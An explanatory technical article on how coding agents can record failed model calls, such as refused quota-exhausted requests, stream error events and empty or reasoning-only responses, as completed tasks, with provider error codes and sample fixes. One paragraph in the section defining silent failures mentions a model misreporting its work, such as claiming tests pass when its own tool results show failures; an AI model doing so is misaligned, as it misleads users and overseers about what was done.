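# Silent failures in coding agents: when an exhausted API quota is read as a finished task

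## How a coding agent calls a model, and what makes a failure silent

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model work on software by reading and editing files, running commands and looking at the results. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are examples. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, so the agent sends a request over the network each time it needs output from the model. Each request and its response make up one model call. The number of calls grows with the size of the job, from a handful to dozens.

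Providers meter these calls and give each customer a quota, which limits use or spending over some period. Once the quota runs out, the provider refuses further calls until the period ends or somebody raises the limit. Well-built software reports the refusal and stops, but faulty software can turn it into an empty answer, treat that as the end of the work, and record the task as complete. The user then sees the task marked complete, with no error message and no change in the code.

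### One bug fix, call by call

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a small job from start to finish. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The agent sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a file reader, an editor and a command line. The model can only return text, a structured request to use a tool (a tool call), or both; it cannot run the tools itself.

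The model's first response contains a tool call to run the test suite. The agent's software runs it, three tests fail, and the software adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The second response contains tool calls to read `auth.ts` and its test file. The third contains tool calls to edit `auth.ts` and rerun the tests, and all three now pass. The fourth response has no tool call, only a sentence reporting the fix. The software then stops and gives that sentence to the user.

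This cycle is the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle at OpenAI. Codex resends the whole conversation with every call and keeps each request independent of the last. The bug fix above is therefore four separate requests, and a provider can accept three of them and refuse the fourth. Bolin also notes that the agent's main product is often the code on disk, but that its closing message "signals a termination state in the agent loop". The loop stops because of what the response contains, regardless of the state of the files.

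Agents can also start other agents. A subagent begins with a fresh conversation, and Anthropic explains that only its final response goes back to the parent, as a tool result. So a person, a script or another model may read an agent's final response.

### What each layer hands on

A response passes through several pieces of software before anyone records an outcome, and each has its own way of signalling trouble.

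| Layer | What it does | What it hands on | How it signals failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Runs the model | An HTTP status, then a body or a stream of events | An error status, or an error event in the stream |
| Gateway (optional) | Forwards requests to one of several providers | The same | The same, or an error object under a success status |
| SDK | Library that sends requests and parses responses | A message with a stop reason | An exception, or an error item in the stream |
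| Agent loop | Runs tools and calls the model again | A result object, and an exit code if the agent runs as a command | An error label, a nonzero exit code |
| Runner | Starts agents and reads how they ended | A record for each task | The record "failed" |

"Transport" here means any code that carries a model call: the HTTP client, the stream parser, the SDK, the gateway, or a script that wraps a command-line agent and reads its output.

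HTTP, the protocol of the web, puts a three-digit status at the head of every response. A status of 200 means success. Numbers in the 400s mean that the server refused the request because of a problem with the request or the account, and numbers in the 500s mean that the server itself had a problem. An exhausted quota normally produces a status in the 400s. The response also has a body, and according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, the body of an error is always structured data with a type and a readable message. The program that first receives the response therefore has the information it needs to recognize the failure.

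Streaming complicates this. Models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and many agents ask for the pieces as they are produced. The server then holds the connection open and sends a series of short labelled messages called server-sent events. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* gives their order: a `message_start` event with no content, the content in pieces, a `message_delta` event, and finally `message_stop`. The stop reason, a field that records why the model stopped generating, is empty at the start and arrives only with `message_delta`, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*. Typical values are `end_turn` when the response ended naturally, `tool_use` when it asks for a tool, and `max_tokens` when it hit its length limit. OpenAI's *Streaming events* lists a different closing message for each outcome, including `response.completed`, `response.failed` and `response.incomplete`.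 The closing message of a stream is called its terminal event, and a program that never receives one can't assume that the whole response arrived.

A server sends the status before the rest of the response and cannot change it if an error follows. Anthropic gives the example of an overload, which normally produces a status of 529 but can also appear as an error event in a stream that began with 200. OpenRouter, a gateway that offers many providers' models through one interface, sends 200 as soon as a provider accepts the request, before the model generates the first token. If that provider and every backup then fail, the status is still 200 and the error is in the body. Even without streaming, the customer can receive a 200 whose body contains an error object and no answer. OpenRouter does send an error status when the customer's own account has run out of credit. The status is therefore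 a fairly good guide in the plain case of an exhausted quota, but a program that checks only the status will miss some failures.

SDKs report errors in different ways. Anthropic's raises an exception, which halts the program unless other code catches it. If the problem looks temporary, the SDK by default retries twice first. In Vercel's AI SDK, a general-purpose toolkit, ordinary calls also throw exceptions, but streams can carry errors as items among the other items, and the caller is responsible for checking for them, according to Vercel's *Error Handling*. Vercel's troubleshooting page *streamText fails silently* explains that an exception might crash the server. This design is sensible for a website with many visitors, but when a request fails, a caller that collects only the text from such a stream gets an empty string and no exception.

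When the loop ends, the agent produces a result object. In Anthropic's version, the field to check for failure is the label, which is either `success` or one of several errors, including `error_during_execution` for a failed API call. The object includes the final text only under `success`. It also includes a stop reason, which is easy to misread because on an error result it normally comes from the last response that arrived. If a run fails on its third call, for example, the result can show the stop reason from the second call, which succeeded.

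The runner comes last. It may be a job in a continuous-integration system (a service that builds and tests code automatically), a program working through a queue, or ten lines of shell script. It often starts the agent as a command and can read the text that the command prints and its exit code, a number that every process returns when it ends, with zero for success. Google's *Headless mode reference* assigns 1 to a general error or API failure, 42 to bad input and 53 to a run that exceeded its turn limit. Anthropic's Claude Code also exits with a nonzero code when a run fails, but it prints a failure inside the run as the result, on the same output channel as an ordinary answer. Codex prints only the agent's final message on that channel and sends its progress reports elsewhere. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* describes a separate event format, with `turn.completed` and `turn.failed`, for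 scripts that require more detail. A runner that keeps the text and discards the exit code can therefore mistake an error message for an answer, or have nothing to read.

All of these interfaces have a place for an error. The information disappears in the code that joins one to the next.

### What counts as a silent failure

A silent failure is a failure that the next component, or the user, receives as a normal result. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on which component receives it. When a provider refuses a request, the HTTP client receives an error status and a message, but one function call later the refusal can look like a normal result.

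Definitions of a silent failure differ slightly. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, counts any failure "whose error signal never reaches a human in actionable form". This includes cases where every program passes the error along correctly but the alert goes to a mailbox that nobody opens. The component-level definition excludes those cases, but it usually makes it possible to identify the line of code where the error signal was lost. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) adds a useful distinction between the silent failure, which is the response the agent receives, and the silent fault, which is its cause. For example, several different faults can produce the same empty string.

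Older work on dependable computing uses "silent failure" for a component that stops delivering anything, which is nearly the opposite of what happens here. A component that stops responding will eventually trigger a timeout. When the quota is exhausted, a response arrives promptly and in the right format, so no timeout fires.

A crash, unlike a silent failure, is easy to detect. The process exits with a nonzero code and usually prints an error trace. The same refused call may cause either failure. They differ only in the information that reaches the next component, so a crash is often the better outcome.

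A silent failure is also different from a wrong answer from a working model. Suppose the model misunderstands a bug, edits `auth.ts` and breaks the login page. The call succeeds, the stream ends properly, and the stop reason is `end_turn`. These signals are correct because they concern the delivery of the response, not its quality. Tests and code review can catch the bad edit, but checking status codes more closely won't.

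The third related failure is a model misreporting its work, for instance by writing that all tests pass when the tool results in its own conversation show that they failed. Whether this counts as lying depends on what one thinks a model can know or intend. When the quota is exhausted, however, the provider rejects the request and no model runs. If the log contains "task completed", the words come from a template in the runner. The model's honesty is therefore irrelevant, and retraining it would not help, because the defect is in ordinary code that somebody can correct in an afternoon.

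These cases can look alike from the outside, with the task recorded as done and the work missing. This outcome is called false completion, whatever caused it. A silent failure can cause it, and so can a false report by a model.

### The chain from refusal to "done"

The central case has four steps.

1. The provider refuses the model call because the quota has run out.
2. The transport catches the refusal and returns an empty string in place of an error.
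3. The agent loop finds no tool call in the empty answer and stops, as it would after a closing message.
4. The runner sees that the agent has ended without an error and records success.

In simplified code the whole thing fits in a dozen lines.

```python
def call_model(messages):                        # transport
    reply = http_post(API_URL, messages)
    if reply.status != 200:
        return Answer(text="", tool_calls=[])    # <-- INFORMATION LOST HERE
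    return parse(reply.body)

def run_agent(messages):                         # agent loop
    while (answer := call_model(messages)).tool_calls:
        messages += [answer, run_tools(answer.tool_calls)]
    return answer.text

run_agent([task])                                # runner
record(task, "done")
```

Up to the marked line, the program holds the status, the type of error and the provider's message. After it, the program holds only an object with two empty fields. A model that had finished its work and added no comment would produce the same object, so later code cannot distinguish the two cases from the answer alone. If the marked line had raised an exception, it would have passed through the loop and the program would never have reached `record`.

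Few programmers would write that line so explicitly. More often, the same effect comes from a catch-all handler added to keep a long job from crashing, or from code that reads the field `text` and uses an empty string if the field is missing. It can also come from a stream parser that skips event types it doesn't recognise, or a wrapper that captures a command's output but drops its exit code. Each of these looks harmless on its own. The loop and the runner also contribute, since both treat the absence of an error as a sign of success, but they act consistently on what they receive.

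The damage depends on when the quota runs out. In the four-call bug fix, if the provider refuses the first call, the agent has done nothing. If it refuses the second, the agent has run the tests, and the record shows three failures directly above a task marked done. If it refuses the third, the agent has read both files but changed neither. If it refuses the fourth, the edit is in place, the tests pass, and only the closing sentence is missing. That last failure is as silent as the others, but the record happens to be true. An empty final answer therefore doesn't prove that the work is missing. Checking whether the work was done takes evidence from outside the agent's own report, such as a changed file or a test run.

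## What a provider sends when the quota runs out

The failure begins when the provider refuses a call with an HTTP response, which varies by provider. Developers often call all these refusals "rate limiting", partly because most carry HTTP status 429, Too Many Requests. The term covers four conditions, some of which clear within seconds while others last until the end of the month. Software that confuses them may give up on a call that would soon have worked, or retry one that can't work for weeks.

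### Four conditions called "rate limited"

A short-term rate limit caps requests or tokens, usually per minute. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a "token bucket", in which capacity refills continuously instead of resetting at fixed times. A limit of 60 requests per minute may then be enforced as one request per second, so a short burst can exceed it even if the total for the minute is small. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict how fast a customer's traffic may grow, so a runner that starts fifty agents at once can have requests refused while it is well below its published limits. The correct reaction is to wait and resend the request. The response often has a `retry-after` header with the number of seconds to wait. OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises developers to treat that number as a minimum and add a small random delay, so that many programs don't all retry at once.

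A customer can also use up an allowance that covers a day or a week. Google resets the daily request quotas of its Gemini API at midnight Pacific time. Claude subscriptions have session and weekly allowances, and usage counts against both. According to Anthropic's error reference for Claude Code, one burst of parallel work can exhaust the weekly allowance before the session window resets. Waiting restores access here too, but it may take hours or days. The program should stop, record the task as unfinished and resume after the reset.

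A provider refuses requests when a customer reaches a spend cap or runs out of prepaid credit. The provider may set the cap according to the customer's tier, or the customer may set a lower one. Retries fail until the month ends or somebody adds credit or raises the limit. According to Google's *Billing*, when a prepaid balance reaches zero, every key in every project on that billing account stops working at once, so one team's overnight job can halt another team's agents. The moment of refusal is also hard to predict. Google's billing data can lag by about ten minutes, and according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, recorded spending can slightly exceed a limit before the limit is enforced.

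An overload error means the provider is short of capacity, not that there is a problem with the customer's account. Anthropic's overload errors don't count against the customer's quota. Waiting usually helps. Switching to another model may also help, because Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model.

### What each service sends

The table draws on the two pages called *Rate limits*, OpenAI's *Error codes*, Google's *API errors* and OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging*. Where Google has two entries, there is one for each of its programming interfaces, GenerateContent and Interactions.

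| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | OpenRouter | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term rate limit | 429 `rate_limit_error`, often with `retry-after` | 429, sometimes with `retry-after`; code `slow_down` if traffic rose too fast | 429 `RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED` or `rate_limit_exceeded` | 429 `rate_limit_exceeded`, sometimes with `retry-after` | Wait, then resend |
| Spent quota or subscription window | 429 with the plan's quota headers | 429, as for a short-term limit | 429 `RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED` or `quota_exceeded` | 429 for the daily limit on free models | Stop, resume after the reset |
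| Spend cap or empty balance | 429 `rate_limit_error` without `retry-after`, 400 `invalid_request_error`, or 402 `billing_error` | 429 with one of four billing codes | 429 `RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED` in users' reports | 402 `payment_required`, or 403 for a budget | Stop, add credit or raise the limit |
| Overload | 529 `overloaded_error` | 503 `server_is_overloaded` | 503 `UNAVAILABLE` or `service_unavailable` | 503 `provider_overloaded`, or a 429 from the provider | Wait, or change model |

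OpenAI sends 429 for every limit and puts the cause in `error.code`. The billing codes are `credit_balance_exhausted`, `organization_spend_limit_exceeded`, `project_spend_limit_exceeded` and `organization_usage_limit_exceeded`. The last refers to a monthly limit that OpenAI assigns, which a customer can only ask OpenAI to raise. All four may share the broader type `insufficient_quota`.

OpenAI's Python SDK raises the same exception, `RateLimitError`, for any 429, so a program that catches it and waits will do so even when the account has no credit left. OpenAI tells developers not to retry billing errors, yet the first sample wrapper in its *Rate limits* guide retries every `RateLimitError`, making up to six attempts. With no credit left, the wrapper would fail six times before passing the error on, so the error would be delayed but still reported.

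Google's older GenerateContent interface uses the same status, `RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED`, for per-minute, daily and spending limits. The suggested remedy is to wait a short time and try again, which is good advice for a per-minute limit but not for a daily one. For the newer Interactions interface, Google's *API errors* page lists `rate_limit_exceeded` for per-minute or per-second limits and a separate `quota_exceeded` for the daily quota.

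Google is less clear about empty balances. Its *Troubleshooting guide* lists depleted prepaid credits among the problems behind errors such as 400, 402 and 403, which a program should not retry. But in a post on Google's developer forum, *429 "prepayment credits are depleted" despite valid key*, a user reports a 429 with `RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED`. Another post, *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), reports the same status for a monthly cap. Two customer complaints can't establish how often this happens. If the reports are accurate, though, Google's SDKs would retry an empty balance as if it were a brief rate limit, since they retry 429s by default.

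In the first post, listing the available models and counting tokens both succeeded with the same key, while every request to generate text failed. The provider refused only the billable calls. A runner that tests its connection with a free call before starting work would therefore not detect the problem.

Google Cloud's *API errors* lists both an exceeded quota and a shortage of shared server capacity as possible causes of a 429 error on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. The status code alone therefore doesn't show whether the quota ran out or the servers were overloaded.

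OpenRouter uses different statuses for its own money limits. It sends 402 when the account lacks credit and 403 when an administrator's budget or a key's own limit is spent. The 403 includes a `resets_at` field that gives the time when access returns, but no `retry-after` header, because the wait is usually hours or days. Another kind of 402 clears by itself. OpenRouter reserves an estimated cost for each request in progress, and many requests running at once can fill the reserve even though the balance is positive. That 402 does have a `retry-after` header, and its `limit_source` field reads `openrouter_in_flight_budget`. None of the common SDKs retries a 402 automatically, so the program has to handle the retry. The status code alone doesn't reliably indicate how long the wait will be, since this 402 can clear in moments and a 429 ("too many requests") can last for weeks.

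### Anthropic's spend limits

Anthropic's spend caps can cause 429 errors that last for weeks. Each standard usage tier has a monthly cap, currently $500, $1,000 or $200,000. A customer who reaches it loses access until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, unless Anthropic grants a higher limit sooner. Until then, the API returns a 429 with the type `rate_limit_error`, the same status and type it returns when a customer sends too many requests in a minute. The response has no `retry-after` header. The SDK's automatic retries also fail, and a hand-written loop that waits and resends on every 429 could keep running until access is restored.

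The missing header is a clue, but other 429s can lack it too. On the Messages API, the main interface for model calls, the reliable sign is an `error.details.error_code` value of `enforced_spend_limit_reached` in the response body. If traffic grew too fast, the value is `ramp_limit_exceeded`. A program that reads only the status and the type can't distinguish these cases.

Customers can also set a spend limit below the cap. When they reach it, the API usually returns 400 with the type `invalid_request_error`, as it does for a badly formed request. Anthropic documents no separate error code, so a program has to read the error message to learn the cause and the date access resumes. A program that treats every 400 as a fault in its own request might shorten the conversation and try again, or skip the task as impossible to process. Neither would help, because the request was valid.

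Anthropic separately checks limits on the Claude Code workspace (the part of a customer's account that its coding agent uses), and a request over one of those limits can receive a 429 with a `retry-after` header. Reaching a monthly spending limit can therefore produce a 400, a 429 without the header, or a 429 with it, depending on who set the limit and where.

Claude Code has made the opposite mistake of treating a brief throttle as a spent subscription, even though the same company wrote both the agent and the API. Before version 2.1.199, a session on a subscription stopped at the first throttle, although waiting would have cleared it. Current versions retry. They distinguish the two cases by checking for quota headers, which are present only when the subscription is spent.

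### Why matching the wording fails

Because an error's status and type can be ambiguous, many programs search its message for words such as "quota", "billing" or "credit". This works until the provider rewords the message. Anthropic advises developers to catch the SDK's error classes instead of matching text.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, dropped a turn because it did not recognise the wording of a billing message and so did not treat it as a billing error. OpenClaw also received quota errors with status 400, which a rule based on the status alone would have classified as badly formed requests.

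Anthropic's usage-limit messages differ by only a word or two, but that is enough to make a search for an exact phrase miss some of them. The message for a tier's cap begins "You have reached your API usage limits". For a limit that the customer set, the wording is "your specified API usage limits", and for a workspace it is "your specified workspace API usage limits". A search for "your API usage limits" finds only the first.

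Intermediaries also change the wording of errors. When a request fails with status 500, OpenRouter replaces the provider's message with a generic one but keeps its own `error_type` field. A company's proxy may return a web page instead of structured data, so there is no error field to read.

Machine-readable codes are safer, but they change too. OpenAI's *How to handle rate limits* shows an earlier form of the quota error in which `insufficient_quota` is both the type and the code. A program that checks for that code will miss an error that now has the code `credit_balance_exhausted`. OpenAI has also moved `slow_down` from status 503 to 429 on some endpoints, and it asks developers to keep supporting the old form while they can still receive it.

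Some quota errors can be identified only by their message text. LiteLLM's *Error Reference* describes a budget refusal that arrives as status 422 with the catch-all type `api_error`, and only the start of the message identifies it. Kindo's *Messages API errors* describes an exhausted department budget that has the type `permission_error`, with the specific identifier inside the message. Programs therefore sometimes need to match on message text, but this is safest as a last step, after the program has already decided that the call failed. If the pattern misses at that point, the user gets a vague error, whereas in OpenClaw's case the match decided whether the program handled the failure at all.

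Misclassifying a failure can also affect later calls. OpenClaw can hold several sets of credentials for a provider and switch between them after a failure. The change *fix(agents): classify overloaded failures separately* stopped it from recording a provider's overload as a failure of the credentials in use. Before the change, a short overload could affect which credentials OpenClaw chose next, even though the credentials were valid.

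### Errors inside a response that began with 200

Suppose that in the bug fix from the previous section, the provider accepts the second call with status 200 and then runs short of capacity before the model has produced a word. In a simplified version of Anthropic's format, the client receives this:

```text
HTTP/1.1 200 OK

event: message_start
data: {"type": "message_start", "message": {"content": [], "stop_reason": null}}

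event: ping
data: {"type": "ping"}

event: error
data: {"type": "error", "error": {"type": "overloaded_error", "message": "Overloaded"}}
```

Then the connection closes. The client reads the stream with a parser that collects only text:

```python
def read_text(stream):
    text = ""
    for event in stream:
        if event.type == "content_block_delta":    # a piece of the response
            text += event.delta.text
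    return text
```

The status is 200, so the client starts reading the stream. The parser only processes `content_block_delta` events, so it skips `message_start`, which has no text, and `ping`, which only keeps the connection alive. It also skips the `error` event, which contains the cause of the failure in machine-readable form. When the stream ends, the loop exits and the function returns an empty string, without raising or catching an exception.

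The outcome can be worse if the model has already begun its response. For example, it might write "I'll run the test suite first" and the error might arrive before the tool call. The parser then returns that sentence, and the agent loop treats it as a closing message. A check for empty responses misses the error because the response contains text.

The fix is for the parser to raise an exception when it receives an `error` event or when the stream ends without `message_stop`.

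Other services mark the error differently, so a parser written for one format can miss it in another. Google's Interactions interface sends an event whose `event_type` is `error`. OpenRouter's error event looks much like an ordinary piece of the response. It has the usual `choices` list, with an empty string as its content, and an `error` object beside that list. Its finish reason, OpenRouter's name for the stop reason, is `error`. A parser that reads only the content finds the field it expects, adds nothing to the text, and misses the error.

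Software that notices the event can still misclassify it. Docker's agent program, docker-agent, needed a fix because the error object for a failure inside a stream carried status 200, the status of the response that contained it. Many programs retry an error only if its status is 429 or in the 500s, so they give up on an error with status 200, even if it reports an overload, which is worth retrying. For errors inside a stream, programs have to use the type in the event instead of the status.

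Gateways also have to decide what to do with these events. Envoy AI Gateway, an open-source gateway, translates Anthropic's streams for clients that expect a different format. Lin (2026) proposed a change to its translation code in *fix: pass through Anthropic stream errors*, because a valid error event from Anthropic made the gateway's own handling of the stream fail. With the change, the gateway forwards Anthropic's error data to the client and continues with any events that follow. One reviewer asked whether it is always safe to continue after an error, and a comment on the code raised the question of whether the gateway would still add its DONE marker, which signals the end of the stream. Many clients take that marker as proof of a complete response, so if a gateway adds it after an error, a client that ignores the error event will accept a failed response as complete.

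Another approach is to delay the HTTP status. TrueFoundry's *Anthropic stream overload fallback* describes a gateway that holds back the response until the first event with content arrives. If that event reports an overload, the gateway marks the attempt as failed with status 503 and can try another model. In the example above, the client would have received either an answer from another model or an ordinary HTTP error. This doesn't work once the gateway has started sending text to the client, and TrueFoundry does not apply it to Claude models on Amazon Bedrock.

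### Which quota refusals can arrive within a stream

When an account has no money or quota left, the API normally rejects the request before the stream starts. Anthropic and OpenAI document these rejections as HTTP errors, with the statuses in the table. OpenRouter rejects a request that lacks credit or exceeds a budget before passing it to a provider. The chain in the previous section therefore usually starts when code discards an error status, so a careful stream parser alone won't prevent it.

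Some refusals can still arrive after streaming has begun. OpenRouter sends an error event in the stream if a rate limit takes effect during generation, or if a backup provider refuses because of a limit after OpenRouter has already sent its 200 status. Google says that errors in streaming requests to its Interactions interface arrive as events, and it makes no exception for quotas, so a client streaming from that interface should expect `quota_exceeded` in the stream as well as in an HTTP error.

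On an interface that follows OpenAI's Responses format, OpenRouter turns certain length errors into successful completions. An earlier version of its documentation lists four such errors, including `token_limit_exceeded`, which gets the finish reason `length`. OpenRouter defines that error as an exceeded token budget and gives a credit-based cap as an example. Together, the two entries mean that a client that hits a credit limit could receive a successful response that appears only to have run too long. The finish reason would be the only remaining sign of the error, and ordinary length limits, another cause of empty responses, produce the same one.

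### Streams that stop early

A stream can also end with neither an error event nor a terminal event. The network may fail, the user's computer may go to sleep, or a proxy may close the connection after a fixed time. Some of these interruptions raise an exception in the HTTP client, but not all do. Anthropic notes that a proxy or gateway can end the response body cleanly before the response has finished. The HTTP client then treats the download as complete, and only the missing terminal event shows that the response was cut off.

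A connection can also break after the response has finished, in which case nothing is missing. Before version 2.1.222, Claude Code reported such a turn as an error even though it had the whole response. It now keeps the response and ends the turn normally. It is sensible to test whether the response finished, regardless of how the connection closed.

When a stream breaks, an agent can safely resend the request if nothing has arrived. Resending after part of the response has arrived can do damage, because the agent may already have carried out instructions in that part.

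Suppose a response contains two tool calls, one to add a line to a configuration file and one to run the tests. The first arrives complete and the agent runs it at once, but then the connection breaks. If the agent resends the original request, which doesn't include the first tool call or its result, the model will probably generate the same call again, and the file will end up with the line twice. Repeating a test run would only waste time, but other people would notice a repeated command that posts a comment, sends an email or deploys a program.

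OpenAI's general rule is not to replay a request automatically after consuming part of its output. OpenRouter follows the same rule and stops switching between providers once part of an answer has reached the client.

Claude Code resends the request if the stream breaks before any part of the response is complete, or after the model has finished its internal reasoning but before it has begun any text or tool call. If the stream breaks later, Claude Code doesn't resend. It keeps the parts that arrived whole, runs any complete tool calls, and continues the conversation from their results, so the model has a record of what has already happened. An unfinished final part may be lost, so Claude Code adds a notice that the response may be incomplete.

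Text without tool calls is easier to continue. In unattended sessions, such as scheduled runs, Claude Code keeps the partial text and prompts the model to continue, up to three times in a row. If the stream still breaks, the output includes the notice. In the default text format, the notice follows the last completed block of text, so a runner that checks only for empty output will accept the result.

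## Empty responses that have other causes

An agent can also receive a response with no usable text and no tool call when it has plenty of quota left and the provider has accepted the call. For example, the model may have used up its output limit, or a safety filter may have declined the request. Waiting or paying for more quota doesn't fix these failures. Resending the request helps with some of them, but for others it only uses up quota.

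### The empty end of turn

A model can end its turn without writing anything. Anthropic describes responses that have the stop reason `end_turn` and two or three output tokens but no content, typically just after a tool result. As with a refused call, the harm depends on how much of the task is already done.

An agent's software can cause empty responses through the way it builds the conversation. Tool results go back to the model in a user message, and some software adds text after each result, such as "Here's the result". User text then appears after every tool call, and the model follows that pattern by ending its turn. Software can also cause an empty response by sending a finished response back to the model with nothing added.

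Sending the tool result alone removes the first cause. If empty responses continue, Anthropic suggests adding a new user message such as "Please continue", but only as a last resort.

This case is easy to miss. Anthropic's sample code for handling stop reasons has separate branches for tool calls, truncated responses, pauses and refusals. Everything else, including `end_turn`, goes to a default branch that returns the first block of text, or an empty string if there is none. A developer who copies the sample therefore gets no warning when a response has no text.

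Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, had the same gap. *fix(models): surface error when model returns STOP with empty content* (Oppong08, 2026) describes runs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called a tool, the tool succeeded, and the next response had no content, zero output tokens and the stop reason `STOP`. ADK treated that response as the agent's final output, and two of its tests required this behaviour. Google merged the fix in June 2026, and ADK now reports an error with the code `MODEL_RETURNED_NO_CONTENT`. Oppong08 preferred an error to an automatic retry, which would have added delay and cost.

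### Output spent on reasoning

Many current models generate reasoning tokens before they write an answer. The provider bills these as output and counts them towards the request's output limit, even if the customer never sees them. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. If a request allows 4,000 output tokens and the model uses all of them on reasoning, generation stops before the answer begins. This limit applies to a single request and is separate from the account's quota.

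A model can reach its token limit while reasoning and return no visible text. OpenAI marks such a response `incomplete`, gives `max_output_tokens` as the reason, and counts the reasoning tokens separately in its usage record. Anthropic gives the stop reason `max_tokens`. OpenRouter returns status 200 with empty content, the finish reason `length` and a count of reasoning tokens.

A developer measured the effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex in *Responses API* (2026), a forum post, with five trials at each setting. With a 400-token limit, no responses were blank at low reasoning effort, two were blank at medium effort, and all five were blank at high effort. At high effort with an 800-token limit, even a one-sentence request to run the unit tests produced blank responses in all five trials. The samples are small, but the pattern fits the explanation that reasoning uses up the limit. Both limits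 are far below the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI recommends reserving at first.

The right fix is to raise the limit or lower the reasoning effort. Asking the model to continue under the same limit usually wastes calls. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, did this because it treated every response with the finish reason `length` as an answer cut off in the middle. On one of its interfaces, it asked the model to continue up to three times, and the model hit the same limit each time. The attempts took about 30 seconds in total.

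*fix(agent): detect thinking-budget exhaustion on truncation, skip useless retries* (teknium1, 2026) fixed this by making Hermes check whether a response with the finish reason `length` contains anything besides reasoning. If it doesn't, Hermes stops at once and displays a message suggesting that the user lower the reasoning effort or raise the limit. If the response contains part of an answer, Hermes still prompts the model to continue. It also still retries a reasoning-only response with the finish reason `stop`, because the model stopped before reaching its limit and another attempt may produce an answer. A companion change had already raised the default limit for Anthropic's models from 16,000 tokens to each model's maximum, so the problem now arises mainly when users set low limits or the reasoning is very long.

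The field that identifies the cause can be wrong. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user reports that GPT-5 returned an incomplete answer under a 200-token limit, but the status was complete and the reason field was null. A program can guard against this by comparing the output token count with the limit it set.

### Safety refusals

Anthropic runs safety classifiers, programs that check requests and responses for dangerous content, on many of its models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier declines a request, the API returns status 200 and the stop reason `refusal`. If this happens before the model produces any output, the content is an empty list and the output count is zero. A `stop_details` object usually names the policy category, such as `cyber` or `bio`, but the category can be null.

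Coding agents can run into refusals during ordinary work. Anthropic says that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger the `cyber` category, and harmless machine-learning work can trigger `frontier_llm`, which covers help with building competing models. An agent might therefore get an empty response when fixing a security hole but not when renaming a variable.

After a refusal, sending the request to another Claude model often works. This is less useful for the category `reasoning_extraction`, which covers requests for the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and advises changing the prompt, which may mean editing a tool description that asks for a "reasoning" field. A refusal can also arrive partway through a response, and the program should then discard the partial text. Anthropic warns that monitoring only error rates will miss refusals, because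 they aren't errors.

A refusal can also hide a rate limit. Anthropic's API can retry a declined request on a fallback model, but if that model is rate limited or overloaded, the API skips the retry and returns the original refusal. The `recommended_model` field in `stop_details` then gives a model to try directly. A program that checks only the stop reason would treat the request as unacceptable, even though the fallback model might have answered it a minute later. Refused requests also count against rate limits.

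OpenAI has a comparable signal. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists `content_filter` and `max_output_tokens` as possible reasons for an incomplete response. Errors such as `rate_limit_exceeded` appear in a separate `error` field.

### Hosted services that return no text

Sometimes a service reports success but returns no text, and the customer can't tell whether the model wrote nothing or the service lost what it wrote. In July 2026 a customer of Cursor, a company that makes a coding editor and hosts agents, described such a case in *Cursor SDK / Composer 2.5*. Some production runs ended with the status `finished` and a nonzero count of output tokens, but the customer found no assistant text in the result, the conversation record or a replay of the stream. Failed runs had only two to four stream events, and the replay of one had just two, both marking the run as finished. The customer's software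 treated `finished` as success, so users received blank replies.

Cursor's staff first replied that a run can legitimately finish without closing text, for example when its last turn ends on tool calls. They said the tokens came from work earlier in the run, and they ruled out a problem with Composer 2.5, the model in use. But the two runs the customer then listed had no tool calls. Switching to the default model stopped the blank replies, and after a while Composer 2.5 worked again with no other change by the customer. The staff then attributed the blank replies to a temporary problem with the model. They never established whether the model had produced any text in those runs.

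They did advise treating a finished run with no result and no assistant message as a failure and running it again. That is reasonable for runs with no tool calls. A run that made tool calls may already have edited files or posted comments, so the program should check what the run did before repeating it.

The Cognite case has better measurements, but its responses have fewer fields that could help explain the failure. Cognite sells an industrial data platform that includes an interface for building agents. *Agent API returns empty responses (HTTP 200) on generation calls* (Overskeid, 2026) is a customer's report of empty text with status 200 and no error or finish reason. At first the failures seemed erratic. A 28.7K prompt worked at 18:15, all twelve calls at 25K failed an hour later, and a 15K prompt worked at 21:49. The pattern was much clearer in a later comparison on 14 July, when, within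 about an hour and a half, all ten calls with a 28K prompt came back empty and all 33 calls with a short prompt succeeded.

These results make an exhausted daily or monthly quota unlikely, because it would normally have stopped the short prompts too. A per-minute token limit could block long prompts but not short ones, but in the earlier tests, requests to compress or summarize text of similar size worked while requests to generate text failed. The failures involved complex instructions, so the model could have used up its output limit on reasoning, but the customer can't check this without token counts or a stop reason. In early August, Cognite's staff were still asking for a minimal example. Until the cause is known, a customer can shorten or split long prompts and treat an empty reply as a failure.

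### When resending the request helps

If the conversation leads the model to end its turn, resending it will probably have the same result, because the model receives the same input. Anthropic says that sending an empty response back won't work, and that the software should correct the message structure or add a new instruction. An identical retry might succeed, because models generate text with some randomness, and Oppong08 calls the behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite nondeterministic. But the retry doesn't fix the cause. The same is true when the output limit is too low.

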